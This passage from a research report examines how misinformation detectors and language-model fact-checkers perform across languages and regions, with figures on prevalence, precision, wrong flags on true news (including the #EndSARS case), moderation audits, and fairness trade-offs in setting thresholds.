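The same study tested how well six open models could judge whether a fact-check was relevant to a post, using 16,000 pairs in 20 languages. Their average score (the mean of F1 for relevant and irrelevant pairs, out of 100) was 67 when the post and fact-check shared a language and 61 when they did not. The drop is modest, so the shortage of fact-checks seems a bigger obstacle to matching claims across languages than the software's difficulty in comparing posts with fact-checks.

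### Searching and reading in African languages

The Global-Liar statements are all in English; a fluent speaker translated nearly half of the Latin American ones. They show how models handle subjects that their training text covers poorly, but not languages that it covers poorly. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of language with more than 18,000 claims in English and ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

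The health part of the collection uses 93 documents from the World Health Organization. People translated every document and claim from English into the ten African languages. Since the content is the same, if a search system does worse in Hausa than in English, the difference must come from the language. The tests between countries in the previous section lacked this control.

Azime and colleagues scored search results from 0 to 1, with more credit for relevant documents near the top. The best system for searching within one language scored 0.63 in English and an average of 0.42 in the African languages. When they mixed documents in all the languages and asked for every relevant one, including translations, the same system scored 0.23 for English claims and 0.11 for claims in African languages. A search that starts from a Twi claim mostly misses the English page that would confirm or refute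 it, even though the page is in the collection. A system adapted to African languages did better, at 0.22, but still missed most of the relevant documents.

Picking out the sentences that support or refute a claim was also much harder in the African languages. The best score on the health documents was 0.79 in English and 0.41 on average in the African languages. Larger search models hardly improved on small ones. On the second part of the collection, which covers culture and news, an old method that matches words did better in the African languages than any of the neural models.

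The gap was much smaller when a strong model had the document. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a health document supported a claim, refuted it or did not contain enough information. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time. The model classified 88% of the claims correctly in English and 83% on average in the African languages, ranging from 77% in Wolof to 87% in Amharic.

GPT-5.2 scored 98% in English and 80% in the African languages on the culture and news part. The documents in this part differ between languages, so the gap may reflect harder claims as much as weaker reading of the African languages. In Swahili, for example, GPT-5.2 scored 85% on the health claims, which have exact counterparts in the other languages, and 71% on the culture and news claims.

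Smaller open models did far worse. Many scored close to 33% until they received three worked examples. With those examples, one of these models, AfriqueQwen-14B, rose from 34% to 77% on health claims. A platform that chooses a small model to save money could therefore create a language gap that a stronger model would mostly avoid.

Azime and colleagues' annotators wrote the claims from the documents, so the evidence needed to judge a claim was always either in the collection or known to be missing. This is not guaranteed for real rumours. The scores measure how well the models search and read, not whether anyone has published the facts.

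Accuracy can drop in European languages too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) gave two small models from 2024 the fact-checking articles for 190 claims each in English, German, Greek and Romanian. Software first removed the sentences that gave away the verdict. The figures are the share of false claims that the models called refuted.

| Language of the claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
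|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Greek, machine-translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian, machine-translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Different claims in each language could explain part of the drop in scores from English to Romanian. Comparing scores on the same claims before and after translation gives better evidence of the effect of language. Llama's score on Romanian claims nearly tripled after translation, so much of its difficulty must have been with the language itself, but it still scored well below its English result.

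Shah scored only false claims, so a model that refuted everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore measures how many false claims the models miss, but not how many true claims they would wrongly flag. The near-perfect scores in the right-document test depended heavily on easy documents. When Shah altered key details in up to 70% of the most relevant sentences, Llama's English score fell from 80% to 17%. A model with a search tool faces the same problem whenever the first pages it finds are misleading.

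### Models with live web search

The models that Coelho and colleagues tested date from 2024, and much stronger ones that search the live web have replaced them. No known study compares these newer systems' verdicts on true and false claims from different regions, so the current gap is unmeasured. GPT-5.2's health scores suggest that the gap has narrowed when the model has a good document to work from. They don't show whether search finds such documents as often for a rumour in Malawi as for one in Michigan. The closest evidence on that question concerns the sources that the models find.

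In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked three search engines and four language models with web search (GPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok) about 1,901 news events from nine Latin American countries, varying the language of the question and the location of the user. The events were from April and May 2025, after the training cutoffs of all the models. For local users, 41.3% of the news that the search engines returned was domestic. The language models' domestic share was between 3.6 and 11.6 percentage points lower, and their sources were less varied.

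Local sources matter most for events that only the local press covers. If a model can find few of them, a true report in a provincial newspaper may look unsupported, and the model may answer "unclear" or call it false. Having fewer local sources does not necessarily make verdicts worse, because foreign newspapers can accurately report events such as a Peruvian election.

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern when they asked models to write articles spreading false claims. Checking the claims against retrieved evidence reduced the number of such articles by up to 53%, but the benefit varied widely between regions and languages, which the researchers attribute to unequal access to good sources. Because the study tested what models write rather than how they judge other people's posts, it supports the argument about evidence only indirectly.

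Tests of current chatbots on false claims give mixed results. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sites. Popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods that China, Iran and Russia spread, and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries shown above search results did worse. Many journalists cover stories of this kind, so the chatbots presumably had plenty of evidence to find.

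Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, got less encouraging results when it asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. The models repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact had published articles on those subjects, so a published fact-check in English from an established organisation was not always enough to correct the answers. Good verdicts in Hausa or Quechua would require more fact-checks in those languages, but these might not be sufficient.

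The tests that developers use to track factual accuracy are unlikely to reveal a regional gap. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) finds that 362 (8.4%) of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, a widely used test, concern the Global South. Of these, 128 are about Colombia, including 117 that ask when a town was founded. A model could get all 234 questions about the rest of the Global South (5.4% of the test) wrong and still score 94.6%.

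## Who pays when true news is flagged outside the United States?

In the earlier tests, some detectors flagged about a third or more of the true news from a country they were not trained on. These errors do more damage when there is more true news to flag, and most platforms carry far more true news than false.

### How often a flag is wrong

An operator can work out precision from three numbers. If p is the prevalence of false items, h is the hit rate, or recall, and f is the false positive rate, then

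precision = (p × h) / [p × h + (1 − p) × f].

On Indian news, the ISOT-trained detector flagged 48.6% of false items and 32.0% of true ones. At those rates, 10,000 items, 500 of them false, would produce 243 correct flags and about 3,042 wrong ones, so about 7% of flags would be correct. Flagging items at random would give 5%.

A much better detector would also flag many true items. If it classified 90% of false items and 90% of true items correctly, it would catch 450 of the 500 false items but wrongly flag 950 true ones. Its precision would be about 32%, meaning that about two of every three flags would be wrong.

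A flag multiplies the odds that an item is false by the hit rate divided by the false positive rate (h/f), which is about 1.5 for the ISOT-trained detector and 9 for the invented one. At 5% prevalence the odds start at 1 to 19, so h/f must exceed 19 for most flags to be correct. A detector that catches 90% of false items would need a false positive rate below 4.7%. GPT-4o exceeded this ratio when it judged short statements from memory, with a hit rate of 57% and a false positive rate of 1.7%, which give a precision of 64% at that prevalence. Posts by ordinary users would probably be harder to judge than the newspaper sentences in that test.

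These results depend on the 5% prevalence figure, which is a guess for India. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) measured prevalence in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in March and April 2025. The researchers collected posts about the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and local politics from six platforms. Professional fact-checkers labelled a sample weighted by views, as in the Science Feedback study described earlier. The table applies the two detectors' Indian error rates to some of these estimates. Those rates would not apply exactly in Europe, so the precision figures only illustrate the effect of prevalence.

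| Posts | Prevalence | Precision, ISOT-trained detector | Precision, 90% detector | True posts the 90% detector flags, per 10,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, all four languages | 1.3% | 2% | 11% | 987 |
| Spanish, all six platforms | 5.0% | 7% | 32% | 950 |
| Polish, all six platforms | 6.0% | 9% | 36% | 940 |
| Slovak, all six platforms | 7.6% | 11% | 43% | 924 |
| French, all six platforms | 17.5% | 24% | 66% | 825 |
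| French, TikTok only | 43.1% | 53% | 87% | 569 |

If a company used the 90% detector on French TikTok posts, 87% of its flags would be correct. On Spanish posts, two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. However, an honest publisher faces the same 10% risk of a wrong flag on each article in both places. The prevalence of misinformation determines how many wrong flags the operator gets for each falsehood it catches, but hardly affects the number of true posts it flags.

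These prevalence figures are too high for a whole feed because they leave out entertainment, sport and other posts unrelated to public affairs. About half of the search keywords were also ambiguous or tied to misinformation. When Amarasinghe and colleagues counted every post in the sample, prevalence fell to 10.9% in French and 2.4% in Spanish. At 2.4% prevalence, the 90% detector's precision is 18%.

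The choice of keywords also makes the estimates uncertain. For Slovak, Amarasinghe and colleagues calculated a plausible range of 4.5% to 16.7%, which puts the 90% detector's precision between 30% and 64%. An operator there would know only roughly what share of its flags were correct, even though fact-checkers have read thousands of posts. All four countries are in the European Union, and poorer countries with few fact-checkers are less likely to have any estimate.

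An operator can improve precision by screening only posts that users have reported. If 20% of the reported posts were false, about 69% of the 90% detector's flags would be correct. This works best where many people report falsehoods.

Whether a detector is worth using also depends on what happens to the posts it flags. The ISOT-trained detector would flag about 12 true items for each false one it caught, and the 90% detector about two. Twelve wrong flags may be acceptable for catching one dangerous vaccine rumour if a flag only sends a post to a reviewer, but they are hard to justify if a flag cuts the post's audience. The operator also cannot simply subtract one harm from the other, because the newspaper that loses its audience may have no connection with the readers the detector protects.

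### Four groups with something to lose

In *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (2022), Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour argue that the usual debate about free speech considers only the author of a post. They identify four groups with a stake in each decision, three of which come from Kay Mathiesen's work on justice in information science.

Suppose a small Tamil newspaper in northern Sri Lanka correctly reports that the local hospital has run out of insulin, and a detector flags the report even though a nurse has confirmed the shortage. The newspaper is a source of information, the hospital and its patients are its subjects, and people with diabetes are seekers of information. Neumann and colleagues added a fourth group to Mathiesen's three, sources of evidence, and the nurse belongs to it. The table applies their account to this example.

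| Group | Kind of injustice | Harm from a false positive | Harm from a false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of information (the newspaper) | Participatory: they cannot take part in public discussion on equal terms | Lost reach and credibility | Little direct harm |
| Subjects (the hospital and its patients) | Recognitional: the public gets an unfair picture of them | Fewer people learn of the shortage | False stories about them spread |
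| Seekers (people with diabetes) | Distributive: they get worse information than others | They miss a true warning | They act on a false one |
| Sources of evidence (the nurse) | Epistemic: others discount what they know | Their confirmation counts for nothing | The platform ignores their reports of false posts |

The account does not cover how often any of these harms occurs or how to weigh one group's loss against another's. It is useful for deciding which error rate to measure for which group. A platform that wanted to protect newspapers would compare false positive rates between publishers, while one that wanted to protect readers would also have to compare false negative rates between audiences. Neumann and colleagues mention that Facebook reportedly loosened its standards after American conservatives complained of bias. The change meant fewer wrong flags for conservative publishers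 but more misinformation for conservative readers.

Neumann and colleagues also trace errors through three steps: choosing claims to check, finding evidence and reaching a verdict. Developers often define a claim worth checking as one that interests the general public, so a rumour that matters only to an immigrant community may not qualify, even if it is dangerous. When gathering evidence, software that uses only approved sites may find no page about the hospital in Sri Lanka. Search engines can also rank a little-visited local site below a popular one that is no more relevant.

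Small differences at each step can combine into a large one. Suppose software picks 10% of true posts for checking in one language and 20% in another, and the verdict is then wrong for 5% of the chosen posts in the first language and 10% in the second. Then 0.5% of all true posts in the first language get a wrong verdict, compared with 2% in the second, which is four times the rate.

Human review can catch wrong flags, but reviewers are scarcest in the regions where detectors are least tested. Neumann and colleagues counted about 136 fact-checking organisations per billion people in North America, 133 in Europe, 90 in South America, 25 in Africa and 19 in Asia. These counts date from 2022 or earlier and ignore organisation size, but the gap is very large. At the ISOT-trained detector's precision, a reviewer would have to read 13 or 14 flagged items to find one that was false.

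### Why small publishers are more exposed

A false positive rate is an average, and some newspapers may be wrongly flagged far more often than others. Classifiers partly learn to recognise publishers and house styles, as earlier sections showed, so a detector is more likely to leave most newspapers alone and repeatedly flag a few whose style it misclassifies. If wrong flags were spread evenly, a detector with a 10% false positive rate would flag, on average, two of the 20 true stories a local newspaper posted each week, and the newspaper would have no wrong flags in about one week out of eight.

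Repeated errors against one outlet are more serious than scattered ones. Facebook penalizes repeat offenders based on fact-checkers' ratings, but wrong predictions alone could reduce the reach of many of a newspaper's stories while they wait for review. A national broadcaster has its own website, a large direct audience and probably a contact at the platform, while a two-person news page that publishes only on Facebook may have none of these.

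Readers also lose when true news is flagged, especially in towns with only one news page. If ten outlets in a city report a flood and a detector flags one of them, people will still hear about it.

### Wrong misinformation labels in Nigeria

The clearest documented case of wrong misinformation labels outside the United States comes from Nigeria. In October 2020, Nigerians were protesting against a police unit, the Special Anti-Robbery Squad, under the hashtag #EndSARS. Instagram covered images carrying the hashtag with a false-information warning that linked to an article about a different claim. Facebook, which owned Instagram, admitted to Euronews (2020) that it had mistakenly labelled posts supporting the protesters, and said it had let its community down "in such a time of need".

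The Nigerian technology site Techpoint Africa described similar labels on images from Lekki, the district of Lagos where soldiers had fired on protesters. According to the label, fact-checkers had checked "the same information" in another post. This suggests that Facebook had copied a verdict from one post to others, as it does in claim matching, and the link to an unrelated article suggests that at least some of the matches were wrong. Neither account establishes whether software or a person made the error, and the same is unclear for the wrong notices on posts about the Kyiv monastery in 2026, described in the first section.

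Protest images are difficult for this method because the same photograph can appear with a false caption in one post and a true one in another, and a system that matches the image will label both posts the same way. During a fast-moving event, people repost a few pictures thousands of times, so one bad match can affect a large share of the posts about it. The harm in Nigeria went beyond the people who posted, because readers saw warnings on true posts in the days when the facts of the shooting were most in dispute. The harm also reached other countries. Ashley Banjo, a British television presenter, complained that Instagram had blocked his post.

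The label could also have hurt people who never posted anything. In Neumann and colleagues' terms, the protesters were the subjects of the posts, and the people who photographed the events were sources of evidence. A warning on the pictures could make readers doubt what had happened to the protesters.

The #EndSARS hashtag had enough support worldwide to produce a public backlash, after which Facebook corrected the labels. A wrong label on a village news page would attract much less attention, so publicly known cases are a poor guide to how many wrong labels there are or which countries have the most.

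### What audits of general moderation add

Audits of content moderation in general, which covers hate speech, incitement, support for terrorist groups and more, are better than those of misinformation detection. They don't measure the error rates of misinformation detectors, but they are relevant because the companies that moderate hate speech in Arabic or Tamil also label misinformation in those languages, and may face the same shortage of training data and reviewers.

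After its Oversight Board asked for an independent review, Meta hired the consultancy BSR to examine its conduct during the May 2021 violence in Israel and Palestine. BSR (2022) found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, after adjusting for the number of speakers, and that it left up more Hebrew content that broke the rules. Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so it searched much harder for violations in Arabic.

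The software explains only part of the difference. BSR thought Meta's systems picked out more Arabic posts partly because the company's rules on dangerous organisations reflect American legal lists of terrorist groups. In one case, an outsourced worker copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, then disappeared from search results for the hashtag.

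Dialect was another likely cause. BSR suggested that Meta investigate whether its Arabic software made more errors on Palestinian Arabic, and whether posts went to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. These were hypotheses, and BSR did not publish the data behind its findings. It also had no figures for how common rule-breaking posts were in each country, so it could not say what the right removal rate would have been. Without such figures, no one can calculate the precision of misinformation flags either.

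The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries and interviewed moderators and company staff. The table shows the share of respondents who reported that a platform had removed or restricted their content, and the shares who agreed that they were worried about each kind of error.

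| Language group | Had content removed or restricted | Worried about removal of content | Worried about the spread of misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 57.8% | 77.5% | 81.0% |
| Quechua | 42.2% | 69% | 71.3% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41.4% | 62% | 75% |
| Kiswahili | 22.4% | 49.6% | 79.0% |

The first column includes removals that the platform's rules justified, so it is not a false positive rate. Kiswahili respondents most often gave a breach of the rules as the reason for a removal. The figures also depend on what people post and how often. But the gap between Tamil and Kiswahili is too large to be chance in groups of more than 140 people each, so users' experience of moderation differs between languages that all have little training data. About two-thirds of the Tamil respondents who had lost content thought the platform wanted to silence them. A company that explains its decisions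 badly can lose users' trust even when the decisions are right.

The interviews offer a more direct explanation of how errors arise. Moderators in Tunisia received posts from the Gulf in a dialect they knew less well. Kenyans reviewed most of the Kiswahili content, including posts from Tanzania. Some moderators of Tamil content saw only an English machine translation, and nobody told them the original language. Quechua has several varieties, some very different from each other, and people spell the same word in different ways. Thakur writes in *New CDT research report* that poor training data for Maghrebi Arabic dialects significantly reduces the accuracy of automated moderation.

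A misinformation detector trained on Arabic newspapers, which use the standard written language, could fail on posts in Tunisian Arabic because the dialect would be unfamiliar. A company that reported one error rate for Arabic would hide the difference. Human reviewers would not correct all of the errors if the company sent Tunisian posts to people who know only Egyptian or Gulf Arabic.

### Getting a wrong decision reversed

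Authors can get a wrong flag corrected only if they know about it and the platform lets them object. According to BSR, Meta did not notify users when it reduced the visibility of an account's posts as a penalty, although it did tell them when their accounts became harder to find in search. A newspaper penalized this way would see its audience shrink without knowing why.

In 2021, BSR found that users had collected "false" strikes, marks against their accounts for posts that Meta had wrongly removed. A successful appeal cancelled the strike, but users who did not appeal kept theirs. The harm was worse for journalists and activists, who needed their accounts most during the violence. People busy reporting on air strikes were also presumably less likely to appeal.

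The right to dispute a fact-check has depended on who made the post. In 2020, according to Techpoint Africa, publishers could dispute a rating, but users could not dispute one on content they had not created. A Nigerian who shared someone else's photograph from Lekki had to wait for the photographer to dispute the rating. Readers who lost access to a true report had no way to complain either, though Neumann and colleagues count them among those harmed.

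News publishers have had general moderation decisions reversed. The Oversight Board (2025) found that Meta had wrongly taken down a Facebook page about current affairs in Somaliland, along with four of its posts. Somaliland is a self-declared republic where the authorities restrict journalists, so the page may have been hard for readers to replace. The Board asked Meta to improve its appeals process and its systems for preventing mistakes. Its earlier decision, *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), overturned the removal of a news outlet's post about a Taliban announcement on education for women and girls.

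The third case happened in Britain. Tobitt (2025), in *UK local publisher 'deeply concerned' about Facebook account ban ahead of election*, reported that Facebook had disabled the account of the Leicester Gazette, a local co-operative, for breaching rules on "account integrity" and told the publisher it could not appeal. After the trade publication Press Gazette ran the story, Meta's press office helped to restore the account, and Meta called the decision an error. The Leicester Gazette said it would put more effort into newsletters and reconsider its use of Facebook. Its account was disabled even though it is in a rich, English-speaking country, but it had a national trade publication to take up its case.

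Complaints are therefore a poor measure of error. As noted earlier, few Facebook users in the EU complain about misinformation restrictions. This could be either because wrong flags are rare or because many users don't notice the flags or don't bother to complain. The number of successful complaints is a minimum count of errors, and it is probably furthest below the true number where people know least about how to appeal.

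### When the same people suffer both errors

A community whose true news is often flagged may also be poorly protected from false news. Moving a detector's threshold trades one kind of error for the other. But if the detector cannot tell true from false in the community's language, true and false items receive similar scores, and every threshold produces many errors of one kind or both. With the ISOT-trained detector, Indian readers would lose a third of their true news and still see half of the false news.

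*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five openly available systems for detecting hate speech in eleven languages. It measured how often they flagged harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that condemn a slur, and how often they missed hateful sentences that contain no slurs or insults. The study did not test misinformation detection, but its results show two ways moderation can serve a language poorly.

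A simple list of offensive words flagged 53% of the harmless sentences in English, where the list was extensive. In Arabic, it flagged only 4% of the harmless sentences but missed every hateful one. PolyGuard, a language model trained to screen messages in 17 languages, flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences, more than in any other language. It also missed 16% of the hateful Arabic sentences, compared with less than 6% in nine of the other ten languages. Native speakers labelled the same Arabic sentences correctly about 86% of the time, averaged across harmless and hateful sentences, so people could usually tell them apart.

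A platform that published only false positive rates could make the worst service look like the best. The word list flagged none of the harmless sentences in Hindi written in Latin letters, but it also missed all the hateful ones, because its Hindi entries were in another script and matched none of them.

A larger model did not improve hate speech detection equally across languages. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a system gave a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. Across nine languages, the average rose from 65% for a small model to 81% for a larger one from the same family. But in Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 54%. The three researchers have a stake in a company that sells a different approach to detecting harm, and the language models they tested were built to screen requests to chatbots. Still,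 a misinformation detector's average score can also rise without any improvement in some languages.

In the CDT survey, 77.5% of Tamil respondents worried about removals and 81.0% about misinformation, so at least 58% worried about both. Tamil speakers were also the most likely to say that platforms ignored their reports of harmful content. Some Quechua speakers said they posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often left it unmoderated. This lack of moderation helps people who spread falsehoods in Quechua as much as those whose true posts would otherwise be removed.

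Erdocia and Walsh (2026), in *Understanding and Countering Dis/Misinformation from a Multilingual and Minority Language Perspective*, call the lack of moderation and fact-checking in smaller languages a "structural protection gap". They describe speakers as doubly exposed, because disinformation targets them for their identity and the usual defences protect them least. They also warn that software tuned for dominant languages may remove legitimate posts in smaller ones. According to internal Facebook documents that they cite second-hand, about 87% of the budget for classifying misinformation went to English-language content. The documents are several years old, so the figure may not reflect Meta's current spending.

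Falsehoods can go unnoticed in a small language. A pro-Russian network called Pravda set up a news site in Irish as part of an operation that machine-translated content into dozens of languages. Irish fact-checkers learned of it through informal contacts with colleagues, because nobody was systematically monitoring Irish. The direct harm was probably small, since nearly all Irish speakers also read English. The same method could do much more damage in a language whose speakers have few other sources. Schirmer, Walter and Horvát (2025) report in *Disparities by design* that research on marginalised groups, most of it American, also finds that they encounter more false narratives.

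Neumann and colleagues cite a case in India where a mob murdered people whom WhatsApp rumours had wrongly portrayed as a threat. A detector on a public platform might not have prevented this, because WhatsApp encrypts private messages. But false claims can get people killed, so a platform cannot protect the victims of wrong flags simply by switching off its detectors in countries where they work badly.

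### The missing counts

Comparing the burden between countries requires knowing how many true posts each platform flagged as misinformation in each country. The published reports are poorly suited to this. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of platforms' reports on their actions against disinformation under EU law, in which 40% of the actions had no clear geographic scope and 68% had no measure of the outcome. Specialists who evaluate these reports told Erdocia and Walsh that most do not mention smaller languages.

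If a platform gave independent fact-checkers a random sample of 400 posts it had flagged in one country, they could estimate its precision there to within about five percentage points. Multiplying the share of wrong flags by the total number of flags would then give a rough count of the true posts affected. The sample should include posts that the platform lowered in feeds on a prediction alone, since the people who posted them are least likely to know that this happened. It should also record each post's publisher and dialect, because an acceptable national average could hide one newspaper or region that receives most of the wrong flags.

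## Can the errors be evened out, and at what cost?

An operator can improve the detector where it is weakest by using local training data, a larger multilingual model, translation or a correction inside the model. It can also leave the detector alone and set a different score threshold in each country or send doubtful items to human reviewers. The second approach is much cheaper, but it mostly moves errors from one group to another. Researchers have tested several of these remedies only on other tasks, such as sorting news by topic or interpreting requests to a voice assistant, so those results are a rough guide to misinformation detectors.

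### Local data and larger models

The obvious remedy is to train on labelled examples from the affected country. Adding British news to American training data kept overall accuracy fairly steady, and giving one small model a few worked examples more than doubled its accuracy on African health claims.

In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Navya (2026) trained a simple classifier, which counts words and fragments of words, to label tweets in 12 African languages as positive, negative or neutral. They then tested it on Oromo and Tigrinya without training it on examples from either language. Among the tweets it was confident enough to label without human review, it was right 34% of the time in Oromo and 38% in Tigrinya, about the same as guessing among the three labels. A language model would carry over more from other languages, but the result is a reason not to rely on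 confidence as a safeguard in languages missing from the training data.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, found that an older, smaller model trained on examples in 51 languages was more even across those languages than general-purpose commercial services, but less reliable. They sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in all 51 languages, to services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity that return a probability for each possible answer. A request counted as handled automatically if the top probability was at least 0.9. Among requests that a service interpreted correctly in both English and another language, the English version reached this threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often. For the smaller model, the difference was only 1.8 points. However, in its worst language, that model was wrong on 13.9% of the requests it handled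 automatically, compared with at most 8.2% for the services.

A larger model is easier to obtain than local data, but whether it narrows the gap depends on the languages. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) found that English's lead over seven other widely spoken languages almost disappeared in the three largest models they tested. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) found that the gap widened for 16 African languages on four-option general-knowledge questions. Between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models from 2024, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English and from 30% to 39% in the African languages. The stronger GPT-5.2 came within five points of its English accuracy on African health claims when it had the right document, so the best current models may avoid much of this gap, but a platform that has to score every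 post will probably run a smaller model.

### Translating everything into English

Translation lets an operator use an English detector everywhere. In Shah's test of two small models, translation recovered only part of the performance they lost in Greek and Romanian.

Yao and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they translated all the requests into English. The gap in how often correctly interpreted requests cleared the threshold fell to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. The test may favour translation, because the requests were originally English and 18% of the translations reproduced the original wording, but the gap also shrank without those translations. Translation helped less when the researchers set each language's threshold so that 5% of the automatic answers were wrong. English's lead in the share of requests handled then fell from 17.3–18.9 points to 6.7–13.7.

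In Grimbly's African tests, translation closed only about a quarter of the gap in how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, after adjusting for how hard the questions were in English. Translation also takes computing time, which Trieu, Nguyen-Tran and colleagues (2026) measured in *ORBIT* on a small model that checks claims against text and images. Adding a separate translation model nearly doubled the running time, and having the checking model translate took about 20 times as long. With either method, accuracy on evidence in Javanese, Welsh, Māori and Tigrinya rose by less than one point.

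In misinformation detection, a small translation error can also turn a true claim into a false one. And translation doesn't change what a claim is about. In the six-region test, GPT-4o, Claude and Llama did worse on statements from the Global South even though the statements were already in English, so a gap would probably remain after a perfect translation.

### A threshold for each country

Suppose a detector gives higher scores to items that look more false. In country A, true items average 0 and false ones 2. In country B, whose press is less well covered in the detector's training data, true items average 0.7 and false ones 1.9. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The operator chooses a threshold of 1.645 because it flags 5% of the true items in A.

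| Country and threshold | True items it flags | False items it catches | Precision if 5% of items are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1.645 | 5% | 64% | 40% |
| B, 1.645 | 17% | 60% | 16% |
| B, 2.345 | 5% | 33% | 26% |
| B, 1.545 | 20% | 64% | 14% |

With one threshold for both countries, true items in B are more than three times as likely to be flagged as true items in A. Raising B's threshold by 0.7 brings its false positive rate down to 5%, but the detector then catches only a third of B's false items. Lowering B's threshold enough to catch the same share of false items as in A flags a fifth of B's true items. No single threshold for B gives both its publishers and its readers the same protection as those in A.

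This is because the scores of true and false items lie 2 units apart in A but only 1.2 in B. A common measure of this separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen false item scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC is 0.92 in A and 0.80 in B, and moving the threshold changes neither value because it doesn't change any item's score.

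Separate thresholds correct the average error in practice. Vangala and Navya also trained a classifier to sort news in 16 African languages by topic, passing doubtful articles to a person. With one threshold for all languages, the classifier met its overall target, but only 79.5% of the labels it gave Somali articles without human review were correct. With a threshold set on Somali articles, 94.4% were correct. But the classifier then passed 43% of Somali articles to a person, up from 9.5%, compared with less than 8% of Nigerian Pidgin articles.

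*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a similar failure for thresholds set on 1,000 American English examples and then used in other languages. Accuracy among accepted answers was only about one point above the target on the American examples, so a language in which accuracy fell by more than that would miss the target.

The number of local labels an operator needs depends on the guarantee it wants. Vangala and Navya found that 100 to 200 per language were enough to keep wrong automatic labels to a tenth of all items, on average. Yao and colleagues set a stricter target, requiring 90% confidence that no more than 5% of the automatic answers would be wrong. With 300 labels per language, a statistical test could certify a threshold as meeting this target in 63% and 55% of trials on two of the services, and in 11% on OpenAI's. Without the test, thresholds fitted to the same number of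 labels missed the 5% target about half the time on new requests.

The operator of a misinformation detector could score 200 true local items and put the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. The real false positive rate would then probably lie between 2% and 8%. The items must also resemble what the platform carries now. Vangala and Navya set thresholds on one official batch of tweets and tested them on another from the same collection. For Moroccan Arabic, the method kept the correct answer among its options for 80% of tweets instead of the intended 90%. A threshold set for Arabic as a whole, or before an election, could be wrong in the same way.

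### Which errors to make equal

Even a detector that separates true from false equally well everywhere cannot make all its error measures equal if false news is more common in one country than in another. As the previous section showed, a flag multiplies the odds that an item is false by the hit rate divided by the false positive rate. If both rates are the same in two countries, a flag multiplies the odds by the same number in each, so flags are more often right in the country where false news is more common.

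Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put this in one equation. With p for prevalence and the miss rate for the share of false items that a detector lets pass,

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate).

If precision and the miss rate are the same in two countries, the false positive rate must be higher in the country where false posts are more prevalent. In the previous section, fact-checkers estimated that prevalence at 5.0% for Spanish posts and 17.5% for French ones. Suppose a detector misses 40% of false posts and has a precision of 75% in both languages. It then flags 1.1% of true Spanish posts and 4.2% of true French ones, so a true post is four times as likely to be flagged if it is in French. If the operator instead holds the false positive rate at 2% in both languages, with the same miss rate, precision is 61%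 in Spanish and 86% in French, so Spanish readers would have much less reason to believe a warning label.

The conflict disappears only if prevalence is equal or the detector never flags a true item. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It requires that a given score mean the same probability of being false in each group, that true items have the same average score in each group, and that false items do too. All three requirements can hold only if prediction is perfect or prevalence is equal, and they can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or prevalence is nearly equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are computed, so it also applies to human fact-checkers.

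Both papers grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The company behind the score replied that its high-risk ratings were right equally often for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings can be true because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data.

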